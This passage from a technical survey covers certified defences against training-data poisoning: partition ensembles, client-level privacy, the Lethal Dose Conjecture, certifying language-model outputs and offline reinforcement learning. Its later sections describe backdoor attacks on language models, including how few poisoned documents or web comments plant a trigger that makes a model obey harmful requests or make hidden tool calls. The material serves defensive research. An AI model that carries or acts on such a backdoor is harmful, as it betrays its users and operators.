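A lower cap covers more senders but discards more data. Kato and colleagues describe the same trade-off in privacy research, where a cap high enough to keep all of the largest contributor's data requires too much noise, while a lower one can bias the model by leaving out data from the most active users. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) reports the same problem for simple counting tasks.

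Chua and colleagues measured the effect on a small language model using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without noise, raising the cap from two emails to ten improved perplexity from 23.0 to 19.5. With enough noise for a per-sender ε of 1, a cap of five did best, at 34.3, compared with 35.7 for two and 35.2 for ten. Under the weaker guarantee of ε = 8, the best cap was again ten.

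The defender also has to decide which emails to keep, and keeping the longest gave the best results on this dataset. This rule also helps with certification because one inserted email can push out only one other, which makes two changes. If the defender drew ten emails at random from each sender's list, one extra email might change the whole draw.

### Why a per-sample ε says little about a whole client

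Group privacy can turn a per-sample ε into a per-client one, but the guarantee becomes too weak after 120 changes. Even a strict per-sample ε of 0.1 becomes 12 for the client, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of 163,000. A per-sample δ of 0.00001 grows to more than 1, and then the definition guarantees nothing. With confidences of 90% and 10%, the formula from the previous section covers one client only if the per-sample ε is below about 0.009, even when δ is zero.

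Kato and colleagues calculated how quickly the guarantee weakens as the number of records grows, for a typical training run of 100,000 steps. An ε of 2.85 for one record became 2,100 for 32 records and 11,400 for 64. The last figure is far more than 64 times 2.85 because they held δ at 0.00001. Getting that δ for the group requires starting from a much smaller δ for one record, which comes with a larger ε.

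Part of the increase comes from the crude conversion. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) describes a tighter method that calculates how many of the group's samples are likely to land in the same batch and tracks their combined effect. A rough calculation based on this method gives an ε of about 1,000 for the 64 records. This is much better, but a guarantee that lets probabilities change by a factor of $e^{1000}$ is still worthless.

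The conversion works better when the groups are small and the defender plans for them from the start. Chua and colleagues capped senders at ten emails, used a tight calculation for the conversion and set the noise for ten emails rather than one. They compared this with a direct method that averages each sender's gradients and clips the average. At a per-sender ε of 1, the direct method did better, with a best perplexity of 34.0 against 35.0 for the best conversion with that cap. At an ε of 8, the conversion did better, with 28.2 against 29.9.

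In *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023), ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of samples per user, so 60 samples increase it by a factor of about eight instead of 60. The argument relies on each user's samples being random draws from one distribution. This may be reasonable for protecting an honest user's privacy, but a malicious client chooses its samples, so a poisoning certificate cannot use the lower rate. Chua and colleagues tried a different algorithm that relies on a similar assumption and found the assumption too restrictive even for real data from honest users.

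### Features and samples

Neither a per-feature nor a per-sample certificate implies the other, because one falsified column can affect all 60,000 rows and one replaced image can affect all 784 columns. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the two kinds of robustness orthogonal.

Per-feature and per-sample certificates overlap for very small attacks. Changing 12 individual pixels anywhere in the training set affects at most 12 features and 12 samples, so both certificates cover it. Both can also cover larger attacks, such as one that alters the same 12 pixels in 250 images. But if the attack alters a different pixel in each of those 250 images, only the per-sample certificate applies.

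A defender can enforce a cap on samples per client by discarding the excess, but a similar cap cannot make a sample radius cover a falsified column. For that, the defender would have to keep most rows from using the column at all, which amounts to dividing up the columns.

Per-client and per-feature guarantees don't imply each other either, for the same reasons. One malicious client can change every column of its own rows, and one falsified column affects the data of all 1,000 clients.

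### Converting limits on size

Some certificates limit how far the attacker moves the data, and these need separate conversions. RAB sets a single limit on the total ℓ2 change. If $m$ images each move by at most $\varepsilon$, the total change is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$, so moving all 60 of a client's images by 1 each gives a total of $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$.

If the limit on each image uses another distance, the defender first has to find the largest ℓ2 change it allows. The table lists these values for images with 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels.

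| Limit on each image | Largest ℓ2 change to one image | Total for one client's 60 images |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 change of 1 | 1 | 7.7 |
| ℓ1 change of 1 | 1 | 7.7 |
| ℓ∞ change of 0.1 | 2.8 | 21.7 |
| 4 pixels altered | 2 | 15.5 |
| None | 28 | 217 |

An ℓ1 budget produces the largest ℓ2 change when all of it goes into one pixel. An ℓ∞ budget does so when every pixel changes by the full limit, and the ℓ2 change is then $\sqrt{d}$ times that limit, where $d$ is the number of features (here $\sqrt{d} = 28$). Rose and Oprea use the same conversions.

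The converted guarantees are valid but wasteful. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 can only make faint changes. The corresponding ℓ2 limit of 2.8 also allows seven pixels to go from black to white, so the defender must also protect against attacks that this attacker could not carry out.

A limit on the size of a change, however, implies no useful limit on the number of altered features, because a tiny ℓ2 change can alter all 784 pixels. Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip, which counts altered features, therefore cannot certify more than plain bagging against an attacker limited only in ℓ2.

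The number of altered features limits the ℓ2 change if the features have a fixed range. Hammoudeh and Lowd use this to translate RAB's largest reported radius on CIFAR-10, which is at most 3, into three pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so altering three pixels completely changes nine values by up to 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 change of at most √9 = 3. If a feature has no fixed range, such as a person's income, altering one value could exceed any ℓ2 limit.

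### Attackers and guarantees

The table applies the three certificates from the invented dataset, plus one for a total ℓ2 change of 3 to the training images. "With a cap" means the certificate applies only if something else also limits the attacker, such as a cap on images per client, change per pixel or accounts per person.

| Attack | 12 features | 500 insertions or deletions | 100 clients | Total ℓ2 change of 3 |
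|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 200 images at 200 different clients | No | Yes | No | No |
| Flip 200 labels held by four clients | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Falsify one pixel in every training image | Yes | No | No | With a cap |
| Put the same ten-pixel sticker on 5,000 training images and the test image | Yes | No | No | No |
| Move every training image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 | No | No | No | Yes |
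| Take over four clients and rewrite or add to their data | No | With a cap | Yes | No |
| Take over one client and send false updates | No | No | Yes | No |
| Register any number of fake clients | No | With a cap | With a cap | No |

The cap in the last column would have to be very tight for the falsified pixel. With 60,000 images, a total of 3 allows that pixel to change by only 0.012 in each.

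### Combining guarantees

A per-client guarantee already covers some combined attacks. Because every sample belongs to a client, a client radius of 100 covers any mixture of malicious clients and altered samples that involves at most 100 clients, such as 60 malicious clients and 40 altered images held by other clients.

Guarantees per feature and per sample are harder to combine. Suppose a defender trains an FPA ensemble and a DPA ensemble on the same data, and both classify a digit as 7. Falsifying up to 12 features cannot change FPA's answer, and inserting or deleting up to 500 samples cannot change DPA's, but either attack might change the other ensemble's answer. If the system answers only when the two agree, it will answer 7 or give no answer under either attack. The attacker therefore cannot make it give a chosen wrong answer, but might stop it from giving the right one.

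The radii cannot be added together, however. An attacker who falsifies one feature in every row and replaces one image can defeat both ensembles while using only a small part of each budget. The falsified feature reaches every DPA submodel, and the replaced image reaches every FPA submodel.

Putting all the submodels into a single vote does not help either. With 100 submodels of each kind, one falsified feature can change one FPA vote and all 100 DPA votes, and 101 of 200 votes is enough to overturn a unanimous prediction. Changing the proportions does not remove the weakness, because one kind of submodel always has at least half of the votes, and some attacker can affect every submodel of that kind with a single change.

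Adding DPA to a defence that protects only the test input fails against the sensor attacker for the same reason. The combinations that work cover all of the attacker's options in one proof. Rose and Oprea's robustness region does this for its four limits, but none of them caps the number of columns the attacker can change.

To cover both rows and columns, each submodel must train on only some of the rows and some of the columns. Hammoudeh and Lowd's версия of FPA that divides both samples and features meets this requirement. If the defender assigns samples by row number, a single radius limits the combined number of falsified features and replaced images. With ten submodels on the invented dataset, each would train on about 78 pixels from 6,000 images, and together they would use only a tenth of the table. If all ten agreed and ties went to the predicted label, the prediction would be safe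 against any five changes, such as three falsified features and two replaced images.

A defender could use the whole table by training a submodel for every pairing of ten groups of features with ten groups of samples. Each of the 100 submodels would have the same amount of data as before. A falsified feature would now reach ten submodels, and so would a replaced image. If the attacker falsifies $f$ features and replaces $s$ images, the number of submodels affected is at most

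$$10f + 10s - fs$$

where the last term avoids counting a submodel twice. Three features and two images affect 44 submodels, so a unanimous vote survives, while three of each affect 51 and could overturn it. Training ten times as many submodels would therefore leave the largest possible radius about the same, but might make the vote more reliable because no data go unused. Neither design covers inserted or deleted samples, because these would shift the row numbers.

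## What each level costs in accuracy and radius

DPA, FPA and FLCert all divide something among submodels, and the defender has to choose how many submodels to use. With more submodels, the attacker may have to change more votes. But each submodel then learns from less, so it makes more mistakes, and every wrong vote cancels out a correct one.

The arithmetic is simplest with two classes. If a share $a$ of the $k$ submodels votes for the correct label, the vote margin is $ak - (1-a)k$, and the certified radius is about half of that:

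$$r \approx \frac{k(2a-1)}{2}$$

The table applies this to a training set of 60,000 samples, with made-up values for $a$.

| Submodels | Samples each | Share voting correctly | Radius | Radius if the share is 5 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 90% | 40 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 70% | 200 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 52% | 200 | None, because the vote is wrong |

Going from 100 submodels to 1,000 halves their lead over random guessing, from 40 percentage points to 20, but there are ten times as many of them, so the radius grows fivefold. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the lead to 2 points, so the radius stays the same. The model also gets much worse, because some test inputs are harder than others, and if 52% of submodels are right on average, fewer than half will be right on many inputs.

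### The ceiling set by the number of units

The radius is at most half the number of submodels, even when the vote is unanimous, and DPA, FPA and FLCert-D cannot usefully have more submodels than there are units to divide. This limit matters most when the units are clients. The HAR dataset has 30 people, whom Cao and colleagues divided into 15 groups, so no radius could exceed seven clients, however accurate the models were. Thirty groups of one would raise the limit to 15, but each model would then train on one person's data, about 260 examples. Training a model for every pair of people would raise the limit only to eight, because nine malicious clients would belong to more than half of the 435 pairs.

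No other kind of defence can certify a radius much larger than half the units, unless its predictions don't depend on the training data. Suppose one set of 30 clients leads to the prediction "walking" and a completely different set of 30 leads to "standing". If both predictions had a radius of 15, a mixture of 15 clients from each set would be within both radii, and the model would have to give both answers. At least one radius must therefore be below 15.

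The lower ceiling, half the number of submodels, is easier to raise because it comes from assuming that one changed unit can change a submodel's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop this assumption for label flips, so their guarantee with ten parts is not limited to five flips. They applied the method to infinitely wide networks, to networks of ordinary width using the limits from Sosnin and colleagues, and to Rosenfeld's linear classifiers.

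### Fewer samples per submodel

In DPA, each submodel trains on fewer examples. Levine and Feizi report results on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, for both ordinary DPA and a variant that protects only against label flips. The radii are measured in insertions and deletions for ordinary DPA and in flipped labels for the variant.

| Attacker can change | Parts | Submodel accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Ceiling |
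|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 25 |
| Anything | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 50 |
| Labels only | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 | 25 |
| Labels only | 100 | 95.0% | 96.8% | 50 | 50 |
| Labels only | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 | 200 |

With 50 parts, an ordinary submodel has about 18 images of each sign, and with 100 it has nine. This reduction halved the submodels' accuracy and cut the median radius to a fifth, even though the ceiling doubled. The label-only submodels share a description of the images learned from the whole training set, so a finer split reduces only the number of labels each one gets. Their median radius stays at or near the ceiling. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 raised the label-only radius from 25 to 124 and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

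Some datasets have too few labels to split. Gosch and colleagues used Cora-ML, a citation network of research papers to be sorted into seven subjects. With 281 parts, each submodel had four labels on average, fewer than one per subject. Even with 80 parts, the vote was only about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single model.

Splitting the links was no better. With more than 50 parts, almost no papers in a part were still connected, so each part's model did about as well as one that ignores links. A model that ignores links is already immune to false ones, so the vote has no benefit over it.

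Gosch and colleagues fill in the missing data within each part. A submodel with four labels spreads them to neighbouring papers, trains on the result and then adds its most confident predictions as labels. To fill in missing links, it predicts which papers are likely to be connected. Each submodel uses only its own part and the trusted data, so a poisoned label still affects only one vote. They report significantly larger guarantees on several datasets, with competitive accuracy.

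### Fewer features per submodel

An FPA submodel is trained on all the samples but uses only a few features of each. The next table gives Hammoudeh and Lowd's results, using the run-off vote for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Submodels | Accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 95.4% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 91.8% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 75.0% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 62.4% | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 53.5% | 5 |
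| Weather | 1 | 92.7% | 0 |
| Weather | 5 | 85.3% | 2 |
| Weather | 21 | 76.1% | 4 |
| Weather | 51 | 55.3% | 1 |

(The paper's main comparison lists the 85.3% for Weather at a radius of 1, the best that randomized ablation reached, but the full results give a median of 2.)

On both datasets the median radius rises and then falls. The first few units of radius reduce accuracy fairly little. On Weather, a radius of 2 lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points, and raising the radius to 4 lowers it by another 9. On CIFAR-10, going from 10 to 13 pixels lowers accuracy by almost 13 points.

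More data would probably help DPA more than FPA. A DPA defender who doubles the training set can double the number of parts and keep the same number of samples per submodel. But each FPA submodel for Weather already trains on all three million rows, and more rows cannot restore a combination of features that no single submodel trains on.

The median can also be a misleading guide to the best number of submodels. The certified accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with a plain vote.

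| Submodels | Pixels each | No attack | 13 pixels | 26 pixels | 52 pixels | 130 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 41 | 78.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 115 | 9 | 62.4% | 47.7% | 33.5% | 7.0% | 0% |
| 250 | 4 | 53.3% | 44.0% | 35.6% | 21.5% | 0% |
| 500 | 2 | 43.8% | 38.8% | 33.6% | 24.7% | 7.7% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 33.0% | 29.7% | 27.0% | 21.7% | 11.1% |

Using 25 submodels gives a larger median radius than using 250, but certifies nothing beyond 12 pixels. A defender who expects an attack on 26 pixels would do better with 250. At 130 pixels, the best option is one submodel per pixel, but its accuracy is barely above the 10% that a model would get by giving every picture the same label.

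### Fewer clients per submodel

Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in FLCert, where using more groups lowered accuracy when there was no attack but let the system tolerate more malicious clients. With 20 groups for the 100 CIFAR-10 clients, it could tolerate at most 10% of clients being malicious, compared with 25% on MNIST.

Small groups lack variety as well as quantity, as with the random groups that had no client with a given digit. More images from the same clients would not fix this, so the defender needs either more clients or some data from elsewhere. FLCert had its highest certified accuracy against small numbers of malicious clients when it used the FLTrust rule, which relies on the server's own clean examples. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the clean examples making up for the small groups. Results were similar across 50 repetitions with different random seeds, so the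 particular grouping mattered little.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Splitting the data more finely helps only if each submodel can still learn from its smaller share of the data. Wang and colleagues' Lethal Dose Conjecture proposes a similar limit for every defence against poisoned samples, including those that do not use voting.

The conjecture, in its exact form, is about a single test input. Let $n$ be the fewest clean samples from which the best learner can predict that input's label with some fixed reliability, such as 90%. The conjecture says that with a training set of $N$ samples, an attacker who knows what clean data look like can reduce any learner to guessing by inserting or deleting, on average, at most a constant times $N/n$ samples. The limit varies by input. On MNIST, for example, a 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so it should also be harder to poison.

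Wang and colleagues proved a case similar to this one. A learner can already sort 50,000 pictures perfectly into ten groups of 5,000, but has to learn the groups' names from labels. It needs about ten random labels before it is likely to have seen one for a cat. If an attacker relabels half the cats as dogs and half the dogs as cats, both groups have the same mixture of labels, and the learner cannot tell which group is which. The attack takes 5,000 changes, which is $N/n$, where $N$ is the number of pictures and $n$ is the number of labels the learner needs.

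If the conjecture holds, the main way to strengthen DPA is to find submodels that learn from less data. Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of each image, doubled and tripled DPA's certified radii this way. The augmented submodels needed only half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB, so the training set could be split into more parts. Wang and colleagues also made three times as many training passes over the data on CIFAR-10 and five times as many on GTSRB, so augmentation may not explain the whole gain.

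The conjecture also implies that DPA is close to the best possible defence, so any defence that clearly beats it must use a better learner. Nearest-neighbour defences had tolerated far more poisoned samples than DPA on CIFAR-10, at low accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used a similar nearest-neighbour method for DPA's submodels, DPA became about as robust.

#### Where labels are noisy

The conjecture seems to fail when the labels are noisy. Suppose the task is to learn which side of a coin comes up more often, and the coin lands heads 51% of the time. A learner needs about 4,100 tosses to get this right 90% of the time. With a million tosses, $N/n$ is about 240, but heads will outnumber tails by about 20,000, so an attacker has to change about 10,000 tosses to produce a tie. This gap grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so no single constant can cover every coin.

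Wang and colleagues' general argument is consistent with this. They consider two possible data sources that call for different answers and differ by a total variation of $\delta$. An attacker can make one look like the other by changing a share $\delta$ of the samples, and a learner needs *at least* about $1/\delta$ clean samples to tell them apart. The conjecture requires that the learner not need many more, but in the coin example it needs thousands when $1/\delta$ is 50.

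For tasks without noise there is a proven result. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who replaces a share $\eta$ of the training set to make the model fail on one chosen input. If some model in the class under consideration makes no mistakes, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to

$$d\,\eta$$

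where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible way. Ignoring constants, a class with $d = 10$ and 0.1% poisoned data has an error of 1%. Without an attack, reaching an error of $e$ takes about $d/e$ samples, so the tolerable share of poison is again about $1/n$. Their learner can also certify most of its predictions.

Deterministic learners are vulnerable to poisoning when labels are noisy. If the labels are like tosses of an almost fair coin, an attacker who knows the next label can change a few past ones so that the majority have the opposite label. A learner that always predicts the majority label is then wrong nearly every time, while guessing at random is wrong half the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can make any deterministic learner's error at least twice the lowest possible on some task of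 this kind.

A randomised learner can avoid this by becoming more likely to predict heads as the share of heads rises, so that changing a few tosses shifts the probability only slightly. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that such learners can keep the additional error to about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, and that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case. For one coin and 1% poisoned tosses, that is about 10 percentage points, again ignoring constants. The guarantee can hold even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices in advance. A deterministic vote like DPA's lacks this protection on inputs that are close to 50–50, but its certificates remain valid because a near-tie gets a radius of zero.

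### Training and prediction costs

Training more submodels need not take proportionally more computation if each one has less data to process. The totals below assume that the submodels train one after another on a single graphics processor. The two defences used different networks and hardware, so the totals show a trend within each defence but can't be compared between them.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Submodels | Minutes per submodel | Hours in total |
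|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| DPA | 250 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| DPA | 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| FPA | 25 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| FPA | 115 | 9.1 | 17.4 |

Training 20 times as many DPA submodels takes only about four times as long, because each trains on fewer images. The time per submodel does not fall in proportion to the number of images because of fixed overheads, which Levine and Feizi note for MNIST. An FPA submodel still processes all 50,000 images, with the missing pixels set to zero, so its training time does not fall at all. Decision trees avoid much of this training time. On Weather, 31 of them took less than five minutes in total, while the single model for randomized ablation took 87 minutes.

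In FLCert, the clients do most of the training. FLCert-D doesn't necessarily require more work from them than a single shared model would, because each group's model is trained on fewer clients' data and converges in fewer rounds.

These submodels can all train and make predictions in parallel if the hardware allows. The defender has to store them all, and Cao and colleagues suggest compressing them to save space. With differential privacy, adding more training runs does not reduce the compute each run needs, because each one draws on the full set of clients.

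Against label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method avoids training so many submodels, at the price of a separate calculation for each one.

### Comparing radii fairly

On CIFAR-10, FPA reached a median radius of 13 pixels and DPA one of nine images, but the larger number does not make FPA the stronger defence. Converting the radii to percentages (1.3% of the columns for FPA and 0.018% of the rows for DPA) does not make them comparable either. Falsifying 13 pixels in every training image alters 650,000 pixels in total, while nine new images contain about 9,200. But an attacker with access to an upload form can easily add nine images and may have no way to alter the same pixels in everyone else's.

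To compare defences with different units, the defender has to choose one attack and then find each defence's certified accuracy against it. If the attacker inserts eight images, DPA with 50 parts certifies at least half of the test images and FPA certifies none. If the attacker puts a ten-pixel sticker on the training and test images, FPA certifies at least half and DPA certifies none. The cost of the attack also matters, as the example of fake accounts shows.

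Comparisons between defences that certify the same unit should hold accuracy roughly constant, since almost any defence can get a larger radius by giving up some accuracy. At about 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the median radius was eight pixels for FPA and seven for randomized ablation. At 62% to 63%, it was 13 pixels for FPA and 10 for randomized ablation. Hammoudeh and Lowd also suggest matching how much of the input each submodel uses, for example by comparing FPA with 25 submodels to randomized ablation that keeps about 41 of the 1,024 pixels.

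When each defence was instead given its best setting at every radius, FPA with the run-off vote had the higher certified accuracy throughout on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, by up to 6.5 and 12.7 percentage points respectively. On Weather and Ames it was ahead at most radii, but randomized ablation was better by less than 2 points at the largest ones. Both comparisons count only changes to the test input.

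## Choosing the unit for language models, trajectories and data collected over time

Images and rows of sensor readings are easy to count. The right unit is less obvious for web text, where one person may write hundreds of pages, or for recordings of games, where a defender could count games or single moves. When data arrive month after month, counting months may make more sense than counting samples.

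### Certifying generated text

DPA certifies one prediction, but a language model makes a long series of them. It predicts each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. If poisoning changes the third token, a certificate for the fourth no longer applies, because it was computed for the original first three.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, published in February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker solve this by taking a vote on every token. They fine-tune one submodel on each part of the training data. The submodels receive the same prompt and vote on the first token. The system adds the winner to the text, and the submodels vote on the next token. If an attacker cannot change the result of any of the first ten votes, the first ten tokens stay the same, so the radius for a passage is the smallest radius of any token in it.

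Ghitu and Wicker call this guarantee stability, and it is often stricter than necessary. Advice on cleaning a kitchen counter can begin with "You" or "To" without harming anyone, but it should not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. They therefore add a guarantee called validity, which means that the attacker cannot make the model produce a chosen harmful output.

Suppose 20 submodels vote on the first word of the reply to a dangerous request. Twelve choose "Sorry", seven "I" and one "Unfortunately". It takes three changed votes to make "I" win, so the stability radius is two. An attacker who wants the reply to begin with "Sure", which has no votes, needs at least seven changed votes. Taking six from "Sorry" and one from "I" leaves those words with six each and gives "Sure" seven. The validity radius is therefore six.

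#### Tool calls and preference data

AI agents often call tools, such as a program that transfers money. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters to choose among 150 tools, splitting 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and training a submodel on each. For the median test case, they report that an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid call. The system picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the 500 submodels one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3.

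The median may be too high, because the formula printed in the paper needs correcting. It gives the number of votes the harmful output would end up with, not the number the attacker has to change. The two numbers are equal if the harmful output starts with no votes, as "Sure" does. But if 300 submodels choose one tool and 200 another, the formula gives 250 for the second tool, although changing 51 votes is enough.

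Another experiment used preference data, in which each sample is a pair of answers and a record of which one people preferred. Ghitu and Wicker split the pairs into 20 parts and trained three small models to avoid harmful answers. The table shows validity when the attacker can poison nine pairs. The horizon is the average number of tokens of a harmful answer that the attacker cannot make the model produce, even if the model has already produced the tokens before them.

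| Model | First token certified, each prompt separately | First token certified, 100 prompts jointly | Horizon, separately | Horizon, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 54.8% | 99.0% | 9.2 | 22.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 26.2% | 95.5% | 8.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 38.6% | 92.6% | 8.6 | 21.2 |

The paper's headline result, over 90% certified with horizons of more than 20 tokens, comes from the joint certificate. This certificate assumes the attacker has one budget for all 100 prompts and so must corrupt the same nine submodels for each.

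The separate figures are a safer guide than the joint ones, which are hard to reconcile with them. For about a third of prompts to Gemma2-2B, seven well-chosen submodels are enough to produce the harmful token. On most of those prompts, nine submodels picked at random would also be enough, so a single attack should defeat at least a quarter of all prompts rather than the reported 4.5%. The optimisation problem printed in the paper also has a condition reversed, which lets the attacker change only submodels that already vote for the harmful token.

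Guaranteeing a response's exact wording is harder than guaranteeing that it isn't harmful. Even with the run-off vote, the certified text averaged about eight tokens at a poisoning budget of one and about one token at a budget of nine.

Ghitu and Wicker also ran a backdoor attack that made models mention a target such as Tesla whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". In the cases where the attack worked best on a single model, voting cut its success rate from 40–49% to below 6%. No certificate guarantees this improvement, because the attack poisoned about 10% of the preference pairs, enough to reach all 20 parts. The submodels may also have had less time to learn the backdoor, since each trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model.

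All these certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. The submodels start from the same pretrained model, so poison in its original training text could change every vote.

### Why a count is more useful than a percentage

Pretraining text comes largely from the open web, where anyone can publish. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and about 0.00016% of the largest's.

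The amount of clean data made little difference even when the model stayed the same size. Souly and colleagues halved and doubled the training text for their two smaller models, and the backdoor still needed a similar number of poisoned documents. In fine-tuning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. A likely reason is that clean data never contain the trigger, so adding more does not train the model to respond to it differently.

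A budget stated as a percentage is misleading here. A budget of 0.001% of the text would allow about 70 poisoned documents for the smallest model, fewer than the 100 that failed, and about 1,600 for the largest, six times as many as the attack needs. A budget of 250 documents describes a working attack on either model and is closer to what the attacker has to produce.

Certifying a pretrained model against that many documents would be very difficult. With DPA, a radius of 250 requires at least 500 submodels, even if they all agree. Splitting the largest model's 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million for each. Souly and colleagues followed a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which makes 520 million tokens enough for a model of 26 million parameters, while their largest model has 13 billion.

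The figure of 250 applies to a simple backdoor that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run a malicious command, but 2,500 documents had only a weak effect after later training on clean data. In *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden tool calls during fine-tuning, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. A defender therefore needs a different count for each behaviour.

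Percentages still suit attacks that aim to make a model worse in general, because clean and poisoned text then compete to affect the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

### Documents, authors or websites

A count of documents also depends on what the defender treats as one document. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one web page into the training data could make that page longer. If the defender assigns whole pages to parts, a page of any length still affects only one submodel. But if the training software cuts pages into pieces and assigns each piece separately, a long enough page can reach every submodel.

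The defender could instead count websites by hashing each page's domain name so that a whole site goes to one part. Someone who publishes 250 poisoned pages on their own site could then change only one vote. This doesn't help against an attacker who posts comments on other people's sites.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. After allowing for text extraction and filtering, they estimated that an attempt to comment on a random page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. Getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated software.

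| Attack | Pages | Websites | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very long page | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 250 pages on the attacker's own site | 250 | 1 | 1 |
| Comments on 250 sites from one account | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| Comments on 250 sites under 250 invented names | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Counting by author covers the most in this table, but it requires knowing who wrote what, and on the open web attackers can invent names as easily as they invent fake clients in federated learning. For pretraining, the website is probably the better unit, provided the defender removes comment sections first. However, all of Wikipedia would then go to a single submodel, and one malicious edit there would use as much of the budget as an entirely hostile site.

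Authors are a more practical unit for fine-tuning data, which companies often buy from outside contractors. If the defender in the preference experiment kept each contractor's pairs in one part, a vote that covers nine pairs would instead cover all the pairs from nine contractors.

### Single steps and whole trajectories

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from recordings of earlier behaviour, without trying anything out itself. Each step of a recording, called a transition, consists of the situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. A whole episode, such as one game, is a trajectory.

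*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates for both single transitions and whole trajectories, because the two units correspond to attacks at different times. An attacker who edits a finished dataset can change one transition and leave the rest of the trajectory alone. But interfering while the data is being collected changes everything that follows, so the whole trajectory counts as poisoned.

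The method uses differential privacy. For transitions, it uses a version of DP-SGD. For trajectories, it uses the client-level method from federated learning, with each trajectory treated as a client, so a trajectory has limited influence however many of its steps are false. The defender trains 50 policies this way and lets them vote on each action.

The table gives results for two Atari games, each with two million recorded transitions. The radius is the average number of poisoned units that cannot change the agent's next action. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the first certified defence for general offline reinforcement learning, applies DPA to trajectories.

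| Game | Method | Average score | Radius in transitions | Radius in trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway | Noise of 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise of 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | not given | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | none | none |
| Breakout | Noise of 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise of 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
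| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | not given | 6.6 |

The transition radii are numerically larger but cover much less data. Freeway has 976 trajectories of about 2,000 transitions each, so 102 trajectories contain about 210,000 transitions, while the transition radius is 160.

However, the trajectory radii for Freeway look too large. The stated batch size suggests that each training step drew about 32 of the 976 trajectories. If so, the approximate formula given earlier for DP-SGD limits the radius to about 100 after one step and about 10 after 100 steps, even if all 50 policies agree.

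Liu and colleagues also certify the agent's overall performance. If $J$ is the expected total reward after training on clean data and $b$ is the highest possible reward, then the expected reward after poisoning is at least

$$e^{-\varepsilon}(J - b\delta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describe the privacy guarantee for all the poisoned units together. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the agent keeps at least 61% of its expected reward. Unlike the guarantee for single actions, this one also works when actions are quantities.

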